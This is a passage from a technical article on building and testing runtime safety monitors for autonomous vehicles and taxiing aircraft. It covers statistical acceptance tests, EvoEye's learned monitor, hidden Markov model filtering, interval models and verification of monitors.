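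Engineers can count both kinds of error by recording the monitor's outputs without acting on them while the original controller keeps driving. They can then test whether its alarms prevent violations in a second set of runs, where the monitor controls the switch.

### How many runs an acceptance test needs

The test in step 2 measures the error rate on a sample, and the true rate over all possible runs of the scenario program may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. If the runs are independent and the engineers don't change the monitor during the test, the measured rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of runs satisfies

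*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 runs. If the engineers can tolerate an error rate of 10%, they should accept the monitor only if it is wrong in at most 5% of the test runs, or 36 of the 738.

Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the requirement to 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs, so five times the precision requires 25 times as many runs. Higher confidence requires far fewer additional runs. With ε at 0.05, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number only from 738 to 1,060.

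With ε at 0.05, the test needs far fewer runs than the 6,040 examples needed to train a small decision tree, because it checks only the finished monitor rather than every possible tree.

The inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so engineers can score each run by the share of its windows on which the monitor is wrong. This lets them use all the windows without treating neighbouring ones as independent. If they count a missed alarm as five times as bad as a false one, the score can range from 0 to 5. Estimating the average score to within 0.05 then takes 25 times as many runs, which is again 18,445.

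In six hours of simulation with Apollo and CARLA, Cheng and colleagues obtained 107 training runs on the highway and 177 at the intersection. At this rate, 738 runs would take about 41 hours on the highway or 25 hours at the intersection, and 18,445 runs would take about 43 or 26 days. A separate limit on missed alarms requires more simulation time, because only runs that end in a crash count towards it. About a third of the highway runs do, so collecting 738 crashes there would take about five days.

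Running several simulators in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Data collection was also slow in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), which notes that CARLA runs in real time and tests its method on 100 runs. For an error rate measured on that many runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence.

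### Fresh runs in every round

Test runs are evidence about a monitor only if they didn't influence it. Once engineers have added the counterexamples from a test to the training data, they can't use the same runs to test the next monitor. A large decision tree could memorise those runs and get every one right, while making as many errors as before on new runs.

The new test runs must also come from the scenario program's own distribution. If a failure-seeking sampler chooses them, engineers have to weight them the same way they weight training runs.

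Even with fresh runs, repeated testing weakens the guarantee. Each test has a probability of up to δ of giving a misleading result, and the loop stops as soon as a monitor passes. With δ at 0.05, the probability of at least one misleading result can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, after ten rounds, and 92% after 50. These are upper limits, but "95% confidence" no longer describes a monitor that passed on the tenth attempt.

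One remedy is to divide the permitted error probability among the tests. For an overall δ of 0.05 across ten rounds, each test gets 0.005 and needs 1,199 runs instead of 738. If the number of rounds is unknown, round *i* can use δ / (*i*(*i* + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than δ. The first test then needs 877 runs and the tenth 1,678. It usually takes fewer runs to use small, rough tests during refinement and save one full acceptance test for the end. But if the monitor fails that test and the engineers go back to training, they have to count the next acceptance test as their second.

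Picking the best of several monitors raises the same problem. For the ensemble study, the researchers trained 100 decision trees, each on 50 simulations, to monitor a car that used a neural network to stay in its lane. To find the best tree, they repeatedly tested one on a random window from 100 further simulations, choosing trees that had done well more often. With 40 trees, this took 10,087 tests under a strict stopping rule and 2,221 under a looser one.

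They then measured the chosen tree's errors on another 500 simulations. This step is necessary because the best-scoring tree among many candidates probably did well partly by chance, so the score used to select it overstates its accuracy. In a few cases, the chosen tree turned out to be hardly better than the average candidate.

### Learning by asking questions

In the refinement loop, the monitor learns from whatever runs the sampler produces, whereas in active learning the learning algorithm selects the examples. The classic version uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the monitor should raise an alarm on a given trace. An equivalence query checks whether a complete monitor is correct on every trace, and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

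For example, suppose the automaton should raise an alarm after three consecutive steps on skid marks, where M is a step on the marks and C is a step on clean runway. The algorithm first queries the traces C and M. Neither requires an alarm, so it constructs a one-state monitor that never raises one. The equivalence query then returns the counterexample MMM.

The algorithm now queries similar traces. CMM doesn't require an alarm, so the monitor's state has to record whether the first step was on the marks. MM doesn't require an alarm either, but MMM does, so one and two steps on the marks must lead to different states. The algorithm finds all four states of the automaton with a few queries. TaxiNet's full set of input symbols would require far more, at least one for each of the 24,576 entries in the automaton's table.

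*Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2025) applies this idea to monitors for computer-controlled physical systems and discusses how to answer the two kinds of query. An acceptance test can replace the equivalence query. The test gives a limit on the monitor's error rate and supplies counterexamples, but it can't prove that the monitor is correct on every trace.

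Membership queries are harder to answer with a simulator because they start with a trace, while a simulator takes a scenario and produces a trace. Engineers can set the time and the weather directly, but distances and steering angles depend on what the system does during the run. Each window in Cluitmans's experiments contained 25 measurements. If each measurement had only ten possible values, there would be 10²⁵ possible windows, so random sampling would practically never produce a particular one. Many of these windows are also physically impossible, for example because a car would have to jump 40 metres between two steps. Unless someone can prove that a trace is impossible, a failed search could mean that it is just rare.

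One matching run wouldn't be enough anyway, because the correct answer is a probability, and estimating it takes many matching runs in realistic proportions. CARLA makes this harder because the same input settings can lead to different behaviour in different runs, as *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) describes. CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed in the scene.

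Junges and colleagues applied their framework to systems whose uncertainty is described by a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. With a complete model, a program can calculate the risk after a given trace without waiting for a simulator to produce that trace, but the result is only as accurate as the model. Their initial results on benchmarks from autonomous systems suggest that the method can learn accurate monitors.

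### EvoEye's monitor

Cheng and colleagues' EvoEye looks for scenarios similar to those in which the monitor was wrong, and uses whatever traces they produce instead of requesting particular ones. The monitor is a neural network with about 25,000 adjustable parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The network reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. Since the number of obstacles varies, the network processes each one separately and combines the results using learned weights. It turns each module's messages into a fixed-length list of numbers and merges the four lists. It does this for each of the last five frames, then combines the results into a single risk score between 0 and 1. Merging the modules' messages allows the network to respond to combinations, such as a planned path that crosses the predicted path of another car. One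 prediction takes 2.49 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Apollo's control cycle lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor in two scenarios. On the highway, six other vehicles cut in or brake suddenly. At the intersection, which has no protected turns, five vehicles cross Apollo's path or turn. They set the alarm threshold on separate validation runs so that about 5% of safe frames would raise an alarm. The table shows the recall, which is the share of dangerous frames that each monitor recognised in the test runs, before any refinement:

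| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| EvoEye's network | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Time to collision | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |

Time to collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules that includes minimum safe distances. The autoencoder works like SelfOracle but takes Apollo's messages as input instead of camera images. EvoEye's network did much better than all three, but it still missed half of the dangerous frames on the highway.

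A warning can be useful even if the monitor misses some of the frames before a crash. EvoEye's network warned a median of 4.2 seconds before the crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection, where warnings based on time to collision came only 1.1 seconds before. But a frame is labeled dangerous only in the last three seconds before a crash, so at least half of the highway warnings came while the correct label was still "safe". Those warnings may have been early signs of real danger, or false alarms that a crash happened to follow.

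The results for whole runs suggest that coincidence played a part. The published precision and recall allow us to work out how many runs contained at least one alarm:

| Scenario and target rate of false alarms | Crash runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Intersection, 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection, 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

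An average highway run in the test set has about 430 frames, so a false alarm rate of 5% per frame is enough to cause an alarm in most safe runs. If the monitor has to flag three frames in a row before raising an alarm, the number of safe highway runs with an alarm falls only from 42 to 39. The simpler methods have the same problem. At the intersection, time to collision gave a warning in all 99 crash runs, but also in all 33 safe ones.

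The perfect score on the highway is also based on few crashes. A monitor that detects only 89% of crashes would detect 25 in a row about one time in 20.

### Searching for the monitor's own errors

EvoEye starts the search with the six hours of uniformly sampled runs that trained the first monitor. It gives each run an error score, the average difference between the predicted risk and the correct label over all windows in the run. Then it repeats the following steps for another six hours:

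1. Pick an earlier run at random and look at the error scores of all runs with similar settings, meaning those within 20% of each parameter's range.
2. If these scores are high or vary widely, probably choose a new scenario nearby. Otherwise, probably choose one from anywhere in the scenario space.
3. Simulate the new scenario and add the run to the training data, whatever the outcome.
4. After every 20 new runs, update the monitor and recalculate all the error scores.

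The probability that EvoEye chooses a nearby scenario depends on the average of the neighbouring scores plus their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose the highest such sum for any run is 1.0. If the scores around a run have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and the probability is 70%. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the probability is 15%.

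EvoEye keeps every run, so it avoids the back-and-forth that comes from adding only counterexamples. But its error score can be high even when the prediction is as good as possible. If a situation leads to a crash half the time, the best prediction is 0.5, which differs from the label by 0.5 whether or not there is a crash. In general, if the true risk is *p*, a perfect estimate has an average error of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The search may therefore keep returning to situations that are unpredictable from Apollo's messages, where more data can't help.

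The score also underrates missed crashes. A run has at most 60 dangerous frames. If the monitor gives all 60 a risk of zero in a 400-frame run and is right about the rest, its error score is 0.15. If it predicts a risk of 0.3 throughout a safe run, its error score is 0.3, twice as high, even though missing the crash is the more serious error. Engineers could correct this by giving dangerous frames more weight.

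Despite these weaknesses, the search worked better than two alternatives with the same six hours of simulation. One was uniform sampling, and the other was AVFuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm to look for collisions. Cheng and colleagues compared them on the original test set and on a "Hard Set", which consists of the dangerous frames that the first monitor had missed and the safe frames from the same runs. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the recall was:

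| Source of additional runs | Highway, all | Highway, previously missed | Intersection, all | Intersection, previously missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 0.0% | 64.8% | 0.0% |
| Uniform sampling | 42.6% | 13.5% | 69.5% | 38.8% |
| Collision search | 39.9% | 12.9% | 65.8% | 30.2% |
| EvoEye's search | 56.4% | 31.2% | 75.0% | 47.9% |

Searching for collisions did worse than uniform sampling in every column. The monitor learns little from a collision it already predicts well, so the best runs for finding faults in Apollo aren't necessarily the best for training its monitor.

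Cheng and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the error scores, the F1 score on the ordinary test set fell by 3.8 points on the highway and 3.3 at the intersection. Without the rule for choosing between nearby and distant scenarios, it fell by 5.8 and 0.7 points. Extra data from the search hardly helped the autoencoder, which lost 0.9 points on the highway and gained 1.5 at the intersection. The autoencoder trains on collision-free frames, so it can't learn from the new runs what a dangerous frame looks like.

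### Whether the gains carry over to ordinary driving

The improvement on previously missed frames looks larger than it is. The first monitor scores zero on these frames by definition, so any monitor that makes different errors will score higher on them, even if it is no better overall. The fair comparison is between the three sources of additional runs, where EvoEye's search clearly leads.

The new monitors also missed some frames that the first one had recognised. Assuming that the Hard Set contains every dangerous test frame the first monitor missed, we can calculate both changes from the published recall, as percentages of all dangerous frames:

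| Additional runs | Highway: newly recognised | Highway: newly missed | Intersection: newly recognised | Intersection: newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 9.0 |
| Collision search | 6.6 | 15.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| EvoEye's search | 15.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 | 6.7 |

On the highway, new misses offset about half of the frames gained by EvoEye's search, leaving a net gain of 7.5 percentage points. With uniform sampling, the losses exceeded the gains. Engineers who test a refined monitor only on its predecessor's errors would not notice such losses.

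Part of the gain at the intersection came from raising more alarms. The threshold was meant to produce false alarms on 5% of safe frames, but the published figures imply that the rate in the test runs rose from about 4.8% to 6.2%. On the highway, it stayed near 7%, so the improvement there didn't come from extra false alarms. The monitor also got better at ranking dangerous frames above safe ones in both scenarios. At the intersection, the probability that a random dangerous frame scores higher than a random safe one rose from 91.8% to 94.3%.

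So the gains carry over at least partly to new runs from the same two scenarios. The test set is small, with 75 highway runs and 132 intersection runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate per run has a margin of about 16 percentage points for the highway and 12 for the intersection. Cheng and colleagues repeated each search three times to reduce the effect of chance, but they don't report how much the results varied.

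Ordinary driving is much less dangerous than either scenario, and a car may go years without a crash. To limit false alarms to one an hour at 20 predictions a second, the monitor would have to raise no alarm on 71,999 out of 72,000 safe frames. At the strictest threshold that Cheng and colleagues tested, which aimed for a 1% false alarm rate, the search raised recall from 25.0% to 32.3% on the highway and from 25.2% to 48.4% at the intersection. It is unknown how much of this improvement would remain at a threshold hundreds of times stricter, and measuring it would take many hours of simulated ordinary traffic.

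## Learning a model of the system and computing risk from it

EvoEye's network, like the decision trees and logistic monitors, learns to connect observations directly with danger. Engineers can instead learn a model of the system that describes which states it can be in, how likely it is to move from one to another, and the sensor readings to expect in each. The monitor then calculates the risk from this model and the observations so far.

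A model can help when violations are rare. Suppose an aircraft leaves the safe area only if it drifts outwards three steps in a row, and each of these steps has a probability of 10%. All three happen one time in a thousand, so there is a 61% probability that they never happen in 500 chances. A direct classifier would then have no dangerous examples to learn from. The model multiplies the three separate probabilities, which are much easier to measure. The result is correct only if the probability of each step depends on where the aircraft is and not on how it got there.

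### Hidden Markov models and filtering

A Markov model assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the monitor can't observe the state itself. It receives an observation at each step, and the state determines how likely each observation is.

A deliberately simple example by van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describes a car on a winter road. The car can be on a dry stretch, on ice or off the road, and it moves between these states with the following probabilities:

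| From | To dry road | To ice | To off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sensor outputs "dry" on a dry road and "icy" both on ice and off the road, so a single "icy" reading is not enough to determine whether the car is still on the road.

Forward filtering calculates how likely each state is, given all the readings so far. Suppose the car starts on a dry road and the sensor then reports "icy". The car is on ice with a probability of 0.9 and off the road with a probability of 0.1. After one more step, and before the next reading, the probabilities are:

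- dry road: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45
- ice: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- off the road: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

The sensor reports "icy" again, which rules out the dry road. The other two probabilities add up to 0.55, so the filter divides both by 0.55. The car is now on ice with probability 0.41 and off the road with probability 0.59. A "dry" reading would have shown that the car was certainly on the road.

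If the sensor makes mistakes, the filter reduces the probability of a state instead of ruling it out. Suppose it wrongly reports "icy" on 10% of dry stretches. The filter then multiplies 0.45 by 0.1 and keeps 0.045 for the dry road, and the probability that the car is off the road becomes 0.325 / 0.595, or 0.55. In general, for each state *s*′,

new probability of *s*′ ∝ Pr(reading | *s*′) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (old probability of *s*) × Pr(*s* → *s*′)

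where ∝ means that the filter scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The monitor calculates the overall risk by multiplying the probability of each state by the risk from that state and adding the results. With a prediction horizon of one step, the risk is 0.25 on ice and 1 off the road. After "dry, icy, icy", the overall risk is 0.41 × 0.25 + 0.59 × 1 = 0.69. To use a longer horizon, engineers only have to recalculate the risk from each state, whereas a direct classifier would need new labels and new training. The filter also needs no window length, because its probabilities summarise everything the monitor has observed since the start.

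If the HMM describes the system exactly, the filter's output matches the ideal monitor's, as Skurka and colleagues show. But engineers have to estimate the HMM's probabilities. When the training data contain only observations, they usually use the Baum-Welch algorithm. According to IEEE's *Hidden Markov models*, it alternates between estimating how often the system was in each state and adjusting the probabilities to fit. Methods based on this algorithm are very sensitive to the starting values, as Skurka and colleagues note. A simulator makes the task easier because it records the true state at every step, so engineers can count the transitions directly.

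### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

Counting gives poor estimates for states that the simulation rarely reaches. Suppose a simulated car on ice has a 0.25 probability of leaving the road. If the car is on ice ten times and leaves the road once, the estimated probability is 0.10, and the monitor will underestimate the danger of ice. An estimate this low occurs by chance about a quarter of the time.

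An interval hidden Markov model (HMM) gives a range for each transition probability, such as 0.05 to 0.55, instead of a single number. It represents every ordinary HMM whose transition probabilities fall within these ranges, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to 1. The monitor calculates the highest risk that any of these HMMs would give for the observed trace.

If the true HMM is in the set, then for every possible trace this maximum is at least the risk given by the true HMM, which is the ideal monitor's output. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its output is never below the ideal monitor's.

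A cautious monitor can still underestimate the risk in a particular run, because the ideal monitor sometimes does. In the earlier taxiing example, the ideal output was 0.20 even for an aircraft with a risk of 0.68. A monitor that outputs 0.25 instead would be cautious but would still underestimate that aircraft's risk. A monitor that always outputs 1 would also be cautious, so Skurka and colleagues look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal one.

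### The blue and orange example

Skurka and colleagues explain the calculation with a three-state model. The system starts in *s*₀, and the observation is always blue in *s*₀ and always orange in *s*₁ and *s*₂. Only *s*₂ violates the specification, and the horizon is one step. The highest possible risk is 0.3 from *s*₀, 0 from *s*₁ and 1 from *s*₂.

The monitor observes blue, then orange. The system has moved to *s*₁ or *s*₂, and the monitor has to find the highest probability that it is in *s*₂. The following ranges are illustrative, except for the maximum of 0.3:

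| Transition | Range | Choice with the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ to *s*₀ | 0.2–0.5 | 0.4 |
| *s*₀ to *s*₁ | 0.3–0.6 | 0.3 |
| *s*₀ to *s*₂ | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3 |

With these choices, the system shows orange with probability 0.6, and half of that comes from *s*₂, so the monitor outputs 0.5. The lowest possible risk is 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14. If the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the ideal monitor outputs 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, which lies between 0.14 and 0.5.

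The monitor can't use the upper end of every range, because 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 add up to more than 1. It also has to make *s*₁ as unlikely as possible, since that leaves *s*₂ as the more likely explanation for the orange reading. The choice of probabilities that gives the highest risk therefore depends on the trace.

Checking every path through the model would take far too long for a realistic trace. If the system can move in two ways at each step, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ paths of 125 steps. Skurka and colleagues avoid this by making one copy of each state for each step of the trace. Paths that reach the same state at the same step share a copy, so a model with 10,760 states needs only about 1.3 million copies for 125 steps. From each copy at the last step, they add a transition to an "alarm" state, with probability equal to the risk from that state, and a transition to a "safe" state with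 the remaining probability.

The problem is now to find the probability that the system reaches "alarm", given that it produces the observed trace. A standard construction removes this condition by sending every run that doesn't match the trace back to the start. In the example, 40% of the runs show blue again and restart. If *x* is the probability of eventually reaching "alarm", then *x* = 0.3 + 0.4*x*, which gives 0.5 as before.

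This leaves a Markov decision process in which each decision is a choice of probabilities from the ranges. Known algorithms find the decisions that maximize the probability of reaching a given state, in time polynomial in the size of the model. The number of copies grows in proportion to the length of the trace, so the whole calculation takes polynomial time. The calculation may use different probabilities for the same transition at different steps, but this can only raise the result, so the monitor stays cautious.

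### Learning the ranges from simulated runs

Engineers first specify the states and the possible transitions between them. Skurka and colleagues suggest doing this with domain knowledge such as Newtonian physics, which rules out an aircraft jumping from one end of the runway to the other. The probability of each possible transition is initially given as a range from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, so the first model places almost no limit on how likely the transition is.

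The range also has a strength *n*, which is the number of observations it counts for. If the simulated runs visit a state *N* times and *k* of those visits lead to a particular next state, the new limits for that transition are

new lower limit = (*n* × old lower limit + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

new upper limit = (*n* × old upper limit + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

Suppose the probability of moving from ice to off the road starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99 and a strength of 10. After ten visits to ice, one of which leads off the road, the lower limit is 1.1 / 20 = 0.055 and the upper limit is 10.9 / 20 = 0.545. This range includes the true value of 0.25, while the plain estimate of 0.10 is well below it. If instead 25 out of 100 visits lead off the road, the range is 0.23 to 0.32.

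The method keeps two values for the strength. It uses the higher one when the new data fit the current ranges and the lower one when they don't, so contradictory data have more influence. After each update, both values rise by *N*.

With ordinary sampling, the ranges for common states soon become narrow, while those for rare states stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore add a form of conformance testing. They sample new traces and calculate the lowest and highest risk that the interval model allows for each. If the average difference between these two risks is below a chosen threshold, learning stops. Otherwise, they select the traces with large differences, work out which states the system was probably in, and start new simulations from those states. In the next round, they test these traces again, along with new ones.

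In one version, the new simulations start from various points along each uncertain trace. In another, they start from the beginning of the trace if the uncertainty is mainly about which state the system is in, and from the end if it is mainly about what happens afterwards. The second version did only marginally better.

Unlike with a directly learned monitor, the extra runs don't distort the estimates, because each probability is a share of the visits to one state and so doesn't depend on how often the engineers chose to start there. Only the probabilities of the initial states have to come from ordinary runs. But the simulator must be able to start in the middle of a situation, with every vehicle at a given position and speed, and not every simulator can.

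This conformance test measures only how much the HMMs within the ranges disagree with one another, whereas the acceptance test described earlier compared a monitor's verdicts with what happened. If all the HMMs are wrong in the same way, learning stops with a narrow range around the wrong risk.

### What the convergence result assumes

Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities, and the monitor converges to the ideal one, as the amount of data grows without limit. The proof assumes that the learned model has the same states as the true HMM and that the engineers know which transitions are possible. When refinement is used, it also assumes a stopping threshold of zero. If the engineers leave out the transition from ice to off the road, every HMM in the set gives it a probability of zero, however much data they collect.

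Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the ranges include the true probabilities at any given moment, which the argument for cautious monitors requires. We can check this for the transition from ice to off the road. With the starting values above, and all visits added in a single update, the range includes the true value of 0.25 with the following probabilities:

| Visits to the state | Width of the range | Probability that it includes 0.25 |
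|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 28% |

With more data, the range is less likely to include the true value, because it narrows faster than the random error shrinks. After 1,000 visits, the range usually excludes the true value, though typically by only about a hundredth. An error this small hardly matters for one transition, but it means the monitor is no longer provably cautious.

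Engineers who want a guarantee can use wider ranges. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 100 visits to the starting state, a range of ±0.14 around the measured share includes the true value with 95% probability. For all the ranges in a model with 502 transitions to be right at once, with 100 visits to each starting state, the range must widen to ±0.22. The wider ranges would make the monitor more cautious, so it would raise more false alarms.

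### Comparison with model-free monitors

Skurka and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks. In the airport models, an aircraft comes in to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives noisy readings of the vehicles' positions. According to Torfah, Boeing provided the problem behind this example for the Assured Autonomy programme. In the evasion models, a robot observes another and has to avoid a collision. The snakes and ladders model is a toy example.

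| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Observed steps | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Evasion, small | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Evasion, large | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport, simple | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Airport, detailed | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport, detailed, with more noise | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

They compared the interval models with two model-free monitors, which learned from the same number of samples. One was a simple regression. The other combined a neural network with conformal prediction and was designed for systems that the monitor can only partly observe. They ran each method ten times and usually tested the monitors on 500 traces.

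Because the benchmarks are themselves Markov models, the researchers could calculate the ideal monitor's output and plot its error rates at every alarm threshold. A good cautious monitor should miss slightly fewer violations than the ideal one and raise slightly more false alarms. On the four smaller benchmarks, the interval models did this at every threshold when they had the correct states. On the simple airport model, they matched the ideal monitor almost perfectly. The regression's error curves differed in shape from the ideal monitor's, and the neural monitor was much less accurate, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its being designed for deterministic systems.

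The comparison somewhat favours the models, because their learner received the true states and the list of possible transitions, while the other two had to learn from observations alone. Skurka and colleagues also didn't test decision trees, or networks that learn from targeted simulations as EvoEye does. The results therefore show the value of knowing a system's structure, but not that a model would beat every direct classifier when the structure is unknown.

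The ranges also affected the risk estimates. On the small evasion benchmark, an ordinary HMM learned by counting underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, though usually only slightly. The interval model almost always overestimated it, even though its ranges carry no strict guarantee. One likely reason is that the monitor uses the worst case for all transitions at once, so a range that is slightly too low has little effect.

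Another benchmark had 15 dangerous regions, each harder to reach than the last. The ordinary HMM had few samples from the rarest regions and sometimes rated high-risk traces as low-risk. The interval model still had wide ranges there and overestimated the risk instead.

Refinement helped on only some benchmarks. On a simplified version of the large evasion model, it produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states, but it made little difference on the simple airport model.

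The methods also differ in how much computing time they need. For the large evasion benchmark, Skurka and colleagues report:

| Method | Learning | One risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model | 110 s with refinement, 220 s without | 20 ms |
| Ordinary HMM | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

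An estimate every 20 milliseconds is fast enough for a system that sends 20 readings a second. But these traces have only 12 steps, and the calculation grows with each added step.

None of the methods worked on the largest models. Every monitor was far from the ideal on the detailed airport model and on a simplified version of the noisier one. The experiment on the full version of the noisier model didn't finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they set the stopping threshold too high and violations were much rarer in these models.

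### When the states are wrong

The researchers also tested coarse models, which leave out some of the system's variables and so merge states that differ only in those variables. The convergence result doesn't apply to these models. On the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval model clearly underestimated the risk for some traces, although the ordinary HMM did so more often and the regression missed far more violations. On the other smaller benchmarks, the interval models' risk estimates stayed conservative even in the coarse versions.

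A model can underestimate risk if its state omits a condition that affects safety, as an invented TaxiNet example shows. Suppose the aircraft drifts off the centreline with a probability of 1% per step on clean runway and 30% on skid marks, and that 5% of all steps are on skid marks. If the engineers leave the marks out of the state to keep the model small, it has a single drift probability of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 2.5%. On a long stretch of marks, the true risk of drifting off within the next five steps is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, but the model gives 12%.

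A skid-mark detector wouldn't help, because in this model a reading of "marks" is equally likely wherever the aircraft is and is unrelated to what happens next. More data wouldn't help either, because it would only narrow the range around 2.5%. The conformance test would count this narrowing as an improvement.

Engineers can look for such errors in the simulation data. If the states are adequate, earlier events should make no difference to what happens next from a given state. In this example, the aircraft drifts off 30% of the time after a "marks" reading and 1% of the time after any other reading, so the engineers would discover that the state lacks a variable.

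*Alignment monitoring* (2025) describes how to make a similar comparison while the system operates. At each step, an additional monitor uses the model to predict the next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates an estimate of how well the model matches the system. Another version compares two models, such as a coarse one and a detailed one. The method detected mismatches early on a standard set of benchmarks. But it has to observe the current state, so it suits simulations better than an aircraft whose position is uncertain.

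### Monitors verified against a model

Engineers with an HMM they trust can use it to check a simpler monitor before deployment. Van der Maas and Junges do this for finite automata, which need no filtering during operation. In the winter road example, the automaton raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, the automaton is correct for all traces of up to three readings, because the probability of being off the road is 0.10 after one "icy" reading and 0.59 after two. The automaton can be this simple because each "dry" reading shows that the car is back on the road, so only the readings after the most recent "dry" one matter.

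Their program, ToVer, checks that a monitor raises an alarm on every trace whose risk is above the threshold and on none whose risk is below it. Calculating the risk of a single trace is easy, but the number of traces grows exponentially with their length. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that a wrong verdict is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can efficiently rule out wrong verdicts in every case. ToVer searches for a wrong verdict by building up a trace one observation at a time and restarting runs that don't match it. It uses heuristics to exclude large groups of traces at once.

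ToVer can also learn the automaton. Junges and colleagues had already combined queries about single traces with an uncertainty model, but they checked the finished monitor only on samples. ToVer uses filtering to answer these queries and verification to check the complete monitor. When van der Maas and Junges replaced the verification with tests on up to 100,000 sampled traces, the learned monitor still missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. None of these monitors raised false alarms.

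Here are some of the successful verifications:

| Model | States in the model | States in the monitor | Maximum length | Traces covered | Checked for | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter road | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10⁴ | False alarms | Up to 1 s |
| Winter road | 3 | 2 | 25 | 10¹¹ | False alarms | 21 min |
| Refuelling | 132 | 31 | 10 | 10²² | Missed alarms | 6 s |
| Airport | 128 | 394 | 10 | 10¹³ | Missed alarms | 21 min |
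| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 489 | 16 | 10¹⁰ | False alarms | 81 min |

Verification time depends more on the length of the traces than on their number. The refuelling model has by far the most traces and took six seconds. Even the road model, with only three states, took 21 minutes for traces of 25 readings, which would cover less than half a minute of driving at one reading a second. Verifying much longer or unlimited traces remains future work.

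Allowing either verdict for borderline traces makes the task easier. When van der Maas and Junges accepted either verdict for traces with risks between 0.1 and 0.35, the learned monitors were two to five times smaller, and learning was sometimes much faster. This seems a reasonable compromise, because nobody can justify an alarm threshold to the second decimal place.

The proof applies only to the given HMM, with exact probabilities. If engineers learned that HMM from simulations, the proof rules out errors in the monitor but not in the model. Verifying monitors against the interval models of Skurka and colleagues would account for uncertainty about the probabilities, but ToVer doesn't do this.

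### When a model is worth its cost

A model makes most sense when a few thousand states can describe everything that affects the risk, and when the simulator records those states and can start from any of them. It is especially useful if violations are rare or individual sensor readings are unreliable. The landing aircraft suits this approach because positions and speeds largely determine whether it will collide with a vehicle.

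TaxiNet is much harder to model. Suppose engineers use the coarse division from earlier, which has 768 combinations of time, clouds, rain and skid marks. They also need the aircraft's position and heading, which might take 16 intervals across the runway, 20 along it and 12 for the heading. This gives about 2.9 million states, over a hundred times as many as in the benchmark that didn't finish in 12 hours. Time and weather hardly change during a run, so the engineers could split the model into 384 smaller ones, one for each combination of time and weather, with 7,680 states each. But each model would need its own simulations, and 500 runs would give about one per model.

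By contrast, 500 runs were enough for the first TaxiNet decision tree to identify clear afternoons as dangerous. For a system like TaxiNet, it therefore makes sense to start with a direct classifier and use its results to find which variables matter. If only a few do, a model with only those variables may be small enough to learn.

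## Acting on the monitor's verdict

An alarm only helps if the safe controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Engineers call the states where it can do so "recoverable". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that inertia affects whether a state is recoverable. An aircraft 2 metres from the centreline is still within the 2.5 metre limit. It may be recoverable if it is turning back towards the line, but not if it is heading steeply away.

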